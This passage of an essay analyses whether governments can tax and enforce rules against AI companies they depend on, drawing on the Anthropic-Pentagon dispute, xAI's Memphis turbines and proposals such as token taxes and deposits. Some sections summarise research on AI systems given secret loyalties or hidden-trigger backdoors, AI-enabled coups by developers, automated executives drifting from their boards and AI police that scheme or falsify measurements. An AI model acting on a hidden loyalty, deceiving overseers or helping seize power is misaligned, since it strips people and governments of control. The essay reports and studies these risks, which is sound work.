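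Anthropic argues instead that the state punished it for refusing Pentagon demands. In its request for a rehearing, it warned that the ruling leaves American companies open to such punishment, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Lin's findings support Anthropic's argument. It is hard to see why officials who believed that Anthropic might sabotage their systems would threaten to compel its services, keep using its model in a war, or continue negotiating after the designation.

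The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer shares some of Anthropic's concern. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it asks whether the government could now designate a cloud company a supply chain risk for threatening to shut off a service over unpaid bills. If so, the government could presumably do the same when a company threatens a shutoff over a tax.

Both readings seem partly right, but the government had more power. Anthropic could refuse to sell Claude for two uses, while the government could end the company's contracts, frighten its other customers and still use Claude for seven months. Anthropic estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business, though no court has confirmed that figure. The loss did not cripple the company. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă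 Claude*.

The dispute shows that a government may accept serious disruption to get rid of a supplier, even during a war. The withdrawal model would predict this only if officials valued winning very highly, but they also had other suppliers. Each supplier they exclude makes the remaining ones harder to replace, so OpenAI, Google and xAI probably have more bargaining power with the Pentagon than in February. The dispute does not directly test whether a government would collect a tax from a company it depends on, since Anthropic owed nothing.

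The designation would also be a poor way to keep a supplier that wanted to leave, because it makes leaving more expensive but can't keep the service running. The Defense Production Act might keep it running, at least for a model already in use. The government threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did, so nobody knows how well an order to keep supplying an AI model would work.

### Two earlier cut-offs

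In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use Starlink, the satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, to guide drone boats against the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had switched off coverage near the coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive that same autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

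By his own account of the Crimean episode, Musk, a private executive, decided whether an army could carry out an attack. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX could enforce its decision, because it controls where its network works.

The second case involves the International Criminal Court, which tries people accused of war crimes. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

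The pressure came from the American government, not from a dispute between Microsoft and the court. American sanctions restrict what American companies may do for the people they name. A foreign tax office that runs on American software could face the same problem if Washington objected to one of its taxes. The court has since moved to replace Microsoft's office software with an open-source German product.

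### xAI's gas turbines

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, pollutes by burning gas to power its data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. It is also among the companies that the BBC lists as having signed contracts with the Pentagon during the Anthropic dispute.

xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024 and began running gas turbines there without an air permit. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and the nearest neighbourhoods are mostly Black and already had polluted air. Local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in spring 2025. It argued that the Clean Air Act contains no such exemption, and in June 2025 the NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue. In July the Shelby County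 Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines, which lasts until January 2027.

xAI then built a second set of turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's regulator also let turbines mounted on trailers run without a permit, on the ground that they were mobile and temporary. In January 2026 the EPA issued a rule on new turbines that rejected the idea that portable ones escape permitting. In March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 turbines at the site, over the objections of many residents. The NAACP sued xAI in federal court in April over turbines that it had run in Southaven without a permit.

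Regulators let xAI pollute first and obtain permits later, but this doesn't show that its government work was the reason. The Memphis turbines were running before xAI received its first large Pentagon contract in July 2025, so that contract can't explain why officials initially tolerated them. The county and the state, not the Pentagon, decided on the permits, and they had other reasons to be lenient because xAI promised billions of dollars of investment and substantial tax revenue. The EPA, a federal agency, rejected the legal theory that xAI relied on.

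The dates alone don't show that a federal official asked a regulator to be lenient with xAI because the military needed its models. A stronger case would need a record of such a request. The example does show that a company can benefit from a local government's fiscal dependence on it without threatening anyone.

The Clean Air Act also lets residents sue a polluter themselves when a regulator is reluctant to act. They can ask the court to impose civil penalties, which go to the Treasury, but officials would still have to collect the money.

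### What governments can still compel

The European Union has the strongest new powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike a pollution tax, which charges a company for each unit of harm, these fines punish it for neglecting duties such as assessing risks.

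American states can impose only much smaller penalties. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Both laws rely heavily on what companies disclose about themselves, so the companies partly determine π.

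An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and testimony and take a company to court. It usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can fine one that later breaks an FTC order.

The White House had taken a different approach the day before, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord under which the companies would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and create a board committee on safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The fine in the formula for the effective price is therefore zero, so better detection would not change what a company owes. An auditor might still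 find problems that investors, customers or the FTC would act on.

By early October 2026, two months after the EU's new powers took effect, no fine under them had become public. Two months is too short to conclude that the Commission is unwilling to use them. Regulators have fined AI companies under older laws, with mixed results. For example, Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome later annulled the fine.

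Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition to police. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €90 million for collecting people's photographs without permission. According to the European privacy group noyb, Clearview has ignored the fines. The company says that European law doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in Europe. Its assets are in the United States, where courts do not normally enforce foreign fines. Several US federal agencies are among its customers.

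## Arguments about enforcement in an economy run by AI

Clearview can ignore European fines because its assets are in another country, but people still run the company and staff the agencies that fined it. Several researchers have asked what would happen to enforcement if AI systems did most of this work. No such economy exists, so they reason from premises, some of which are supported by evidence and some of which are guesses.

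### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which humanity dies out, although no single person, company or AI system causes it. Technology companies sell software that does managers' work. Companies that use it outcompete those that don't, until software and robots run most companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing. These companies trade with one another faster than human-run companies can, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies.

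At first people enjoy cheap goods. The companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, so auditors have no records to follow. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

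In another version, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. Eventually, governments could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them. Critch argues that competition leads to the same ending in both versions.

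That ending is a very large externality. A tax on each unit of water or oxygen the companies used up, or a cap on the total, would give them a reason to stop. Critch doesn't discuss such a tax, but the table shows how each premise would affect one.

| Premise | Effect on a tax | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes companies to let software manage them | None by itself, since a government can tax any company | Some: companies already let software make trading and logistics decisions |
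| Automated companies need nothing from outside | They lose little if a government shuts them out of its market | None: no such group of companies exists |
| Auditors lose track of what the companies do | Lowers the detection probability, π | Mixed: companies hide transactions, but scientists have traced hidden emissions from the air |
| Countries loosen rules to attract the companies | Lowers the tax rate | Some: officials near Memphis had economic reasons to be lenient with xAI |
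| Governments cannot stop the companies without a civil war | Lowers the collection probability, s, to zero | A few precedents: the Mughal emperors lost their power to a company with an army |
| The companies use up air, water and land | Creates the harm that the tax would price | Some for local land and water, none for oxygen |

The tax could still work without access to the companies' accounts, because anyone can measure a river or the air, and factories large enough to threaten the oxygen supply would be hard to hide. Critch adds that cheap goods would make it hard to prove harm in court, because American judges in competition cases look mainly at whether consumers are worse off. A tax office needs to show only how much water the company used, not that the company caused harm.

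A government might set the tax too low because other countries have looser rules, but that would be a political failure, not an enforcement failure. A tax set at the right rate could therefore fail only at collection, when a company refuses to pay and the state cannot seize its assets or close its plants.

In the withdrawal model, a state enforces a tax if the benefit, B, exceeds the administrative cost, K, plus the expected loss from retaliation, q·W. If B is the survival of the population, a government that understood the danger would accept almost any W. It would fail to act only if it understood too late or if its forces could not win.

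Delay matters because W grows as people come to rely on a company. Suppose B is $10 million, K is $1 million, q is 0.5, and W starts at $2 million and grows by half each year. Enforcing the tax is worthwhile for six years. In the seventh, W is about $23 million, and the state does better to give up unless new evidence of harm has raised its estimate of B to more than about $12.4 million. Critch's story works only if W grows faster than the evidence does, which is possible, but no data support it.

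### Would aligned companies let it happen?

In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that the story works only if the companies' AI systems are badly misaligned, meaning they don't do what their owners want. He said a company run by an aligned system would also automate, trade quickly and grow, but it would still deliver the proceeds to its shareholders. If the companies were heading for disaster, an aligned chief executive would tell the board and ask for help avoiding it. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

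Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the board and its automated chief executive at first meet regularly to check that the executive's decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to skip them, even after it warns that its decisions will drift. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping meetings, but the boards can't agree to stop. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they want is a central example of misalignment and is what alignment research tries to prevent.

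Other readers asked why the automated executives wouldn't negotiate an agreement themselves. Critch agreed that such a bargain would avert the disaster, but did not expect one without new research on how AI systems and institutions can cooperate. He thought companies' AI systems would agree easily on simple aims, such as producing more, but fail to agree on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value.

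Christiano's objection seems right about harm to shareholders, but a company aligned with its shareholders can still pollute. The owner of Pigou's factory got what he wanted from it, while his neighbours were harmed. Shareholders breathe the polluted air too, but each suffers only a small part of the harm their company causes, like the countries in Barrett's model. Alignment with owners therefore doesn't remove the need for a tax. It would make one easier to collect, because a court with power over the owners can make them order the company to pay.

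Christiano also argued that looking after people costs very little, so companies that do it won't fall far behind. Suppose investors save 99 percent of their income on average and one saves only 95 percent. He estimated that this investor's share of world wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. Critch agreed that the long-run cost was tiny, but he worried that small advantages in the early years, each too minor to alarm a regulator, would add up.

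A low cost would also make enforcement easier. If a company can stop draining a river for $1 a unit and the fine is $100 a unit, a 2 percent chance of paying the fine is enough to stop it. Enforcement would fail only if the chance of collecting the fine were close to zero, so this argument also depends on whether the companies are beyond a government's reach.

Carl Shulman argued that great powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and that only a handful of them would need to agree on a slowdown. Within a country, aligned AI advisers could warn officials if a company planned to overthrow the government, and help them suppress the company. Shulman accepted that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. His argument also assumes that the advisers are loyal to the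 officials rather than to the company that built them.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Critch describes governments too weak to control companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry mostly about stronger governments. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because governments need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and that AI could end this need.

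Kulveit and colleagues begin with tax revenue. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. If AI systems did most of the work, most of the revenue would come from their profits, and the government would have less reason to care how citizens fared. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their people. Some evidence supports the comparison, but oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

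Police and soldiers also restrain a government at present. They come from the population, so a government that mistreats the population too badly will lose their support, and individual officers can refuse an order. AI systems could replace many of them, and could also predict and break up protests. If AI systems drafted laws and interpreted them in court, the law might become too complicated for people to use without AI help. These are forecasts. Governments already use AI for surveillance and legal research, but no government has replaced its army or judges with it.

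The state could tax AI companies and distribute the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues include progressive taxes on AI revenue among their proposals, but warn that citizens who used to fund the government would then depend on it for their income, which would shift influence from citizens to the state. They also expect that the more a rule costs companies, the harder companies will try to get around it, and that countries without such rules will outcompete those that have them. They see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps.

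The earlier model of a ruler who taxes a polluting factory shows how the first mechanism could weaken a pollution tax. The ruler took a third of all income, so he lost a third of any income that pollution destroyed, and his best pollution tax was about $64. If the people harmed no longer earn anything he can tax, he loses no revenue when pollution harms them. His best tax falls to $40, and the factory emits 60 tonnes instead of 36. He can still measure every tonne and collect every dollar, but he has less reason to charge for the harm.

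A pollution tax would also fail to prevent one harm that Kulveit and colleagues fear. They suggest that AI companies might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people could not afford necessities. Someone who loses an auction for farmland is worse off, but the buyer has paid the market price and hasn't damaged anything, so a tax equal to the damage would be zero. People would need income or a right to some of the land, and they would still need a state willing to provide either.

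### A strong state that serves the companies it taxes

The two fears seem to conflict, because a state can fund itself from AI profits only if it can collect tax from AI companies, and in Critch's story it presumably can't. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn that AI might push a society towards either a "despotic Leviathan", a state with too much power over its people, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with advanced AI.

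But the same state could rule most people despotically and still fail to enforce its laws against one company. France before the Revolution came close to this. The General Farm's armed guards pursued salt smugglers across the country, while the king's council protected the Farm from a man the Farm had wrongly imprisoned.

An AI company could reach a similar position through ordinary bargaining. Suppose it supplies the systems that a government uses for policing and tax collection, and also pays much of the government's revenue. The government then has excellent tools for finding and punishing evasion, but it has reason not to use them on a company it depends on for both the tools and the revenue. It can collect enough from the company to pay its bills and still leave the most damaging pollution untaxed. People who protest or block the company's sites would still face effective policing.

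Published figures might not reveal the problem. If 100 identical firms owe a pollution tax and one is exempt in practice, the government still collects 99 percent of what it is owed, which would look better than Europe's or Nigeria's record. But if the exempt firm produces most of the pollution, as the production web would, the tax has almost no effect.

A 2025 reply to Kulveit and colleagues' paper makes this combination look more likely than the paper's own ending. The reader who wrote it doubted that all people would lose power and thought it more likely that a few would gain too much. A co-author responded that many chief executives already don't understand most of what happens in their companies, and that one company cannot fix a problem by stopping if its competitors continue. The reader was not persuaded, and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power and what would stop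 a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people.

They did not settle the argument, but a pollution tax fails whether the companies' owners control the enforcers or nobody does. The reader's version requires fewer conjectures, because rich people have often won exemptions from taxes, while AI systems have never run an economy for their own purposes.

### Forces loyal to one person or to the developer

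A company that bargains for an exemption still depends on officials to grant it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes ways a small group could take control of the enforcers directly. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse to obey, but AI systems that replaced them could all obey one person.

This loyalty might be open. A president could insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and developers might not specify what a robot should do when an order is illegal. Collection would then depend on one person's wishes. A company that wanted to avoid a fine could make a deal with the president instead of having to influence an agency, a court and a collector, and no official would be in a position to object or tell a journalist. A president who disliked the company could just as easily ruin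 it, so this arrangement would give companies little security.

The loyalty might also be secret, so that an AI system appears to serve its user but is disposed to serve someone else. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is a senior executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems did the company's research, the executive could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Armed forces might eventually buy weapons that run on these systems. The group would not need the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other units did not intervene.

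Such a developer would probably pay ordinary taxes and fines, because using the loyalty openly might expose it, and the developer would not risk that to save a small amount. Suppose keeping the loyalty hidden is worth $500 million to the developer. It would pay an $8 million tax, but it might resist a $2 billion fine or an order to break up the company. Officials would see a perfect payment record until they tried to collect something large, and they could not use that record to judge whether they would be able to collect it.

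An AI system with a hidden loyalty to its developer could also act without officials noticing, for example by keeping the developer's tax returns off the audit list. If a supplier threatened to withdraw its services, officials would at least know they had a problem and could look for another supplier.

In another of the report's scenarios, the company can stage a coup even if the government has never bought anything from it. The company automates its own research, then factories and other physical work, and builds a large industrial base. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive responds with a coup, ordering the company's robots to make thousands of small drones that disable military and government leaders. Although the company is rich, it is judgment-proof because nobody can make it pay.

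The evidence for these steps is uneven. Researchers have trained AI models to hide a goal until a particular signal appears, so a basic form of secret loyalty is possible. But in 2025 Davidson and colleagues considered such deception crude and easy to discover, and thought an executive could not add it to a prominent model without other employees noticing. Nobody has shown that a loyalty can survive serious testing and pass from one generation of models to the next. The drone scenario also requires one company to be far ahead of its rivals and the state, and to have robots that can replace factory workers. Davidson and colleagues say that all their scenarios depend on AI much more capable than the systems of the time.

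### Cheap monitoring and AI police

AI could also improve enforcement. Forethought notes that governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they lack staff. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less petty corruption and collect more tax, at least on the surface. An AI inspector could read every return and compare it with satellite images, fuel purchases and electricity use. It would not take bribes or grow tired, and an agency could run thousands of copies.

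The reader who questioned Kulveit and colleagues' ending also expected some form of AI police. In this reader's view, AI systems would sometimes lie or tamper with measurements, as companies do now, but governments would forbid it and other AI systems could keep the worst cases rare. This depends on the police systems being honest. The reader thought they probably would be, but put the chance of AI systems scheming against their developers at perhaps 20 percent. If they did not scheme, the reader still saw perhaps a 10 percent chance that they would lie egregiously or falsify measurements despite some effort to prevent it.

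Cheap legal work could raise s as well as π. European regulators knew which plants had surrendered too few permits, but were wary of fighting too many legal battles over fines. If a plant owes €50,000 and pursuing it would cost €60,000, a regulator has little reason to do so. If AI reduced the cost to €5,000, it would be worth pursuing that fine and thousands like it.

Cheaper enforcement changes much less for a company that the state depends on. In the original example of the withdrawal model, the state enforced the tax only if the chance of withdrawal, q, was below 0.225. If AI reduced K from $1 million to zero, that limit would rise only to 0.25. But if the taxed company also supplied the AI inspectors, and the agency had dismissed its human inspectors, W might double from $40 million to $80 million. The limit would then fall to 0.125, making the supplier harder to tax even though free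 monitoring had made every other firm easier to tax.

Taxpayers will have AI too, and it is hard to predict whether they or the tax authorities will gain more from it. Software that finds errors in a million returns can also help a company write a return whose errors are hard to find. Physical measurements are harder to dispute, so AI will probably help enforce a tax on metered water or stack emissions more than a tax on profits.

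Better enforcement tools can also be used unfairly. Forethought warns that leaders could enforce neglected laws only against their opponents. A tax office that can examine everyone can choose whom to forgive, so a company with friends in government may do better than it would under random audits.

### Enforcement by private bodies

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper on despotic and absent Leviathans, expects much enforcement to move outside the state if governments fail to adapt. In *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he sketches a future for the United States. In the early 2030s, income moves from labour to capital, AI accountants make tax affairs more complicated, and the Internal Revenue Service audits a much smaller share of returns. Regulators enforce only a small fraction of the laws they are responsible for. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts,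 so more disputes go to private arbitrators that use AI judges.

Private regulation fills part of the gap. Insurers and online platforms use AI to check food, workplaces and products, and consumers trust them more than government inspectors. By the late 2030s, the government has handed so many functions to companies that its remaining abilities are "alarmingly derivative on the private sector". This is close to enforcement dependence, although in Hammond's account it results from the slow decline of public agencies rather than any company's plan.

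Hammond presents this as informed speculation, mostly about the future. His main evidence is ride-sharing. He writes that in markets like New York City, taxis went from about 90 percent of trips to about 10 percent in five years, and much of the regulation passed from public commissions to companies that track drivers and riders. The example shows that private enforcement can quickly replace public enforcement when customers prefer it. Hammond also expects some countries to avoid this future by reforming their governments, with Estonia's digital state as a model. In a later interview for Forethought's podcast, he discussed how courts and regulators could be overloaded, and the possibility that AI will enforce existing laws more perfectly.

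Private enforcers mostly punish people by excluding them. A platform can ban a driver, and an insurer can refuse to cover a factory. This works well when the victims are customers, because the enforcer loses business if it ignores them. The people who breathe a factory's smoke are usually not customers of the factory or its insurer, so neither has much reason to act for them.

A private city could deal with some pollution. If one company owns all the land near a factory, smoke lowers the rents the company can charge, so it has a reason to make the factory stop or pay. Hammond imagines cities that fund security and other public goods from land rents. But the owner has no such reason to care about smoke that blows into the next city, or about carbon dioxide, which does most of its harm elsewhere. Private cities would have the same trouble agreeing on a carbon price that countries do, and more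 of them would have to agree.

In an earlier part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond reads Thomas Hobbes's case for an all-powerful sovereign as an argument about externalities. He expects either civil conflict or harsh enforcement where people can easily harm one another by living side by side. By that reasoning, AI that gave individuals more power to do harm would increase the demand for an enforcer while public agencies became less able to meet it.

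AI might also revive Coase's idea that neighbours can bargain with a polluter. Masur and Posner rejected it because thousands of people cannot coordinate, but Hammond expects AI to greatly reduce the cost of bargaining. The original factory can reduce its emissions from 100 tonnes to 40 for $1,800, which would spare its neighbours $3,600 of harm. If 1,000 neighbours each had an AI agent that offered $2, the factory would gain $200 by accepting, and each neighbour would be $1.60 better off. At present, the time a neighbour would spend on a single phone call is worth more than that.

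Each neighbour would still do better to let the others pay. Once the factory had the $2,000, it would save $1,800 by polluting as before. An arbitrator could order it to return the money, but could enforce the order only by controlling something the factory needed, such as its insurance, its bank account or its access to customers, and a company in Critch's production web would need none of these.

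## Proposals to keep enforcement independent of the taxed firms

A state can prepare for a company that might refuse to pay. Better measurement raises π, the probability of detection. Collecting the money earlier, or through another firm, raises s, the probability of collection. Keeping a replacement supplier ready reduces W, the state's loss if a supplier withdraws. Most proposals improve only one or two of these quantities, so a state would probably need several of them.

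### A token tax that cloud companies would audit

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the tokens that AI models process. AI companies above a revenue threshold would pay a percentage of what they bill final consumers for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer is, not the one where the data centre is. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers, so its rate wouldn't depend on harm, as the rate of a pollution tax does, but governments would have much the same trouble enforcing it.

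Many AI companies rent computers from cloud companies, which already record how much computing each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. Under the proposal, cloud companies would also count tokens, audit the AI companies' figures and report the tax due. The audit has three stages, and the cloud company moves to the next stage only if the previous one fails.

| Stage | What happens | Main weakness |
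|---|---|---|
| Outside check | The cloud company compares the AI company's token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model | The AI company controls the model and much of the evidence |
| Standard charge | The AI company pays a rate based on average token use for that type of model | A company that uses fewer tokens than average saves nothing |
| Inside inspection | Outside auditors examine how the model produced its output | The company has to open its systems and may object that this exposes trade secrets |

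The standard charge is modelled on Norway's practice of taxing oil at an official price instead of the price companies report. It would protect revenue, but a pollution tax would no longer give firms a reason to cut emissions. If the original factory had to pay for 40 tonnes regardless of how much it emitted, it would pay $2,400 and emit 100 tonnes.

Irwin and colleagues say that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so a government that introduced the tax now would need inside inspections. Most research on outside checks concerns companies that overcharge customers. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that, under certain conditions, eventually catches a company that misreports tokens and rarely accuses an honest one. *Token Inflation* (2026) examined three other auditing methods and concluded that they can discourage overcharging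 but can't guarantee an accurate bill. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes recomputing each bill from usage records tied to the computation itself, which would be closer to a monitor inside a smokestack.

Under-reported sales are harder to catch than inflated bills. Customers have a reason to complain if they pay for tokens they never received, but they lose nothing when a company under-reports its sales to the government, and may even share the saving. However, a company that does both has to keep two sets of figures, and a tax office could compare its tax return with invoices and card payments, which the company doesn't control.

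The proposal depends most on the cloud company being independent. Irwin and colleagues don't assume that the cloud company and the AI company are the same firm, but they would apply the same requirements if they were, and that firm would then audit itself. Even under Gujarat's old system, the auditors were at least separate firms. Such ties between cloud and AI companies are common. Google sells cloud computing and builds its own models, xAI runs its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that runs a freely available model on its own computers has no cloud company to count its tokens, so Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips.

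The paper also considers whether the United States and China, which control most of the AI supply chain, could veto the tax. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services. The paper argues that a coalition would be harder to stop than one country, and notes that the European Union passed its data-protection and AI laws despite American opposition. The shipping charge is a less encouraging precedent, since 63 countries backed it and still had to postpone it. The EU has an advantage over the IMO because it can pass its own laws and companies want to sell in its market.

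A coalition could also protect its members against a company. In the earlier example, a supplier could afford to abandon a $15 million contract with one government if that discouraged four others from charging it $8 million each. If all five taxed it and promised to cancel their contracts if it attacked any of them, an attack would cost the supplier $75 million in contracts to avoid $40 million in tax. This would work only if the four governments that still had service kept their promise to the fifth.

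The token tax would mainly raise π. It would raise s only if the law also required cloud companies to stop serving an AI company that didn't pay, and if those cloud companies were willing to lose the business.

### Deposits and bonds

A state can secure payment before a firm pollutes, while the firm still needs something from the state. The firm either pays a deposit, which the state returns if the firm complies, or buys a bond, under which a bank or insurer promises to pay if the firm doesn't comply. In the Indian city of Surat, for instance, plants in a permit market for soot and dust had to pay deposits from which the regulator could take fines.

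If the state can't seize anything from the original factory once it has opened (s = 0), the factory emits 100 tonnes and pays nothing. The result changes if the factory has to deposit slightly more than $6,000 before opening. If it ignored the tax and were caught, it would owe $10,000 in fines, so it would lose the whole deposit. With a 70 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss is slightly more than the $4,200 cost of complying, so it complies.

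The state still has to inspect a factory that has paid a deposit. At a π of 0.3, fines average only $30 a tonne even if the state collects them in full, and the factory emits 70 tonnes however large its deposit. Deposits also tie up money. At 5 percent interest, a $6,000 deposit costs the factory $300 a year, which a large company would hardly notice but a small one might struggle to find. A bond is usually cheaper, but then the state has to be able to collect from the bank or insurer.

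A refundable deposit also leaves the money with the state when officials do nothing, because the company gets it back only after proving its emissions. Under an ordinary fine, the company keeps its money if a nervous official fails to act. A deposit should therefore help most when officials are reluctant to confront a supplier, although the supplier can still threaten to withdraw unless they approve its refund. Companies could reasonably fear that governments would invent violations to keep deposits, so they would probably want an independent court to rule on disputes.

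The main objection to deposits is that they only work if the state can stop firms that haven't paid them from operating. xAI ran turbines in Memphis for about a year before it had a permit. If officials tolerate that, a company can operate without a deposit too. Deposits also work badly for rare disasters, because no company could set aside enough money to cover them.

### Measuring from outside the plant

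Measurements that don't require the polluter's help can raise π even when a company controls its own meters and has won over its auditors. Air samples exposed the illegal production of CFC-11, road tests exposed Volkswagen's software, and aerial photographs let campaigners count xAI's turbines.

Air samples and satellite estimates often leave room for argument. The air samples didn't show which factories were making CFC-11, and a satellite estimate may be too rough to base a firm's bill on. A government can use such estimates to decide where to send inspectors, or it can presume they are right unless the firm proves otherwise. The second approach would give firms a reason to install good meters, but it would also punish honest firms when the estimate is too high.

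Outside measurement can also come to depend on the taxed firms. If an AI company's software reads the satellite images, the company may be measuring its own pollution. Publishing the raw images and air samples would let universities and foreign governments check the results. These checks work better for smoke, heat and gas than for harm that AI systems do online, which may leave no trace outside the company's records and the victim's computers.

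Measurement also does nothing for s, so officials still have to collect the fines.

### Collecting at a bottleneck

A government can tax something that the polluter has to buy from someone else. For carbon dioxide, it could tax the companies that sell coal, oil and gas, because a fuel's carbon content largely determines how much carbon dioxide it releases. The sellers would add the tax to their prices. This raises both π and s, because a few pipelines and ports are easier to watch than thousands of chimneys, and a seller can stop deliveries to a customer that doesn't pay.

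A fuel tax is less suitable for soot. A factory that installs a filter burns as much coal as before and pays the same tax, so it has no reason to buy the filter unless the government gives it a refund.

For AI companies, the obvious bottlenecks are electricity, gas and chips. A related idea is to tax computation itself, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax. They object that a company that finds a way to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation pays half the FLOP tax, although the tokens replace as much human work as before. This is a flaw in a tax meant to make up for lost wages, but it is closer to an advantage in a pollution tax, since half the computation needs roughly half the electricity.

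A tax on the sale of chips would be simpler still, because few companies make advanced ones. But the buyer pays it only once, so running a chip constantly incurs no more tax than leaving it switched off, and a company with a large stock could go years without buying more.

Collecting a tax at a bottleneck doesn't work when the polluter owns the bottleneck. Google designs its own AI chips. xAI generates some of its own electricity, which a tax on utility bills would miss, although xAI still has to get the gas from somewhere. Critch's production web would buy nothing from outside, so it would have no bottleneck to tax. The company at the bottleneck may also become powerful. If one chip maker collected most of a government's revenue from AI, the government might come to treat it as the French crown treated the General Farm.

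### Several suppliers

As the withdrawal model showed, a second supplier reduces W if it doesn't leave at the same time as the first. Governments already spread some of their work among several suppliers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. But the same commentary notes that offices in every branch of the American government use the same few models.

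A tax on a whole industry is the hardest case because the companies may all withdraw together. Suppose four companies supply a government, and taxing each one brings a benefit of $10 million and costs $1 million to administer. If one withdraws, the others take over its work and the state loses only $5 million, so taxing any one of them is worthwhile even if it is certain to leave. If all four withdraw, nobody can take over and the state loses $80 million. The net benefit of taxing all four is $36 million, so the state should go ahead only if the chance of a joint withdrawal is below 45 percent. Competition law might prevent the companies from agreeing to leave together, if the state could still enforce it.

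A government can also have other suppliers under contract without being ready to use them. The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude and still needed more than seven months to switch. A government could practise by moving part of its work from one supplier to another every year, which would be expensive but would show how large W is.

### Publicly owned computing

A government could run its most important systems on its own computers, with a model that it owns or that anyone may use. The model wouldn't have to be the best available. If it could do enough of a tax office's work to cut W from $40 million to $8 million, the tax would be the better choice in the original withdrawal example at any q, since $10 million exceeds $1 million plus $8 million.

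Irwin and colleagues mention AI as a public utility as an alternative to compare with token taxes, but they do not develop the idea. The main difficulty is that a public data centre would still need chips, repairs and engineers, mostly from the companies it is meant to replace. If those companies withdrew, it could keep running for a while, as the Pentagon's installed copies of Claude did, but it would fall behind. A government that owned most of the industry would also have to tax itself, and Nigeria's experience with its state oil company suggests that this is hard to do well. A small public system for courts and tax offices would avoid most of the problem of the government taxing itself, because the polluters would remain private.

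### People where force is used

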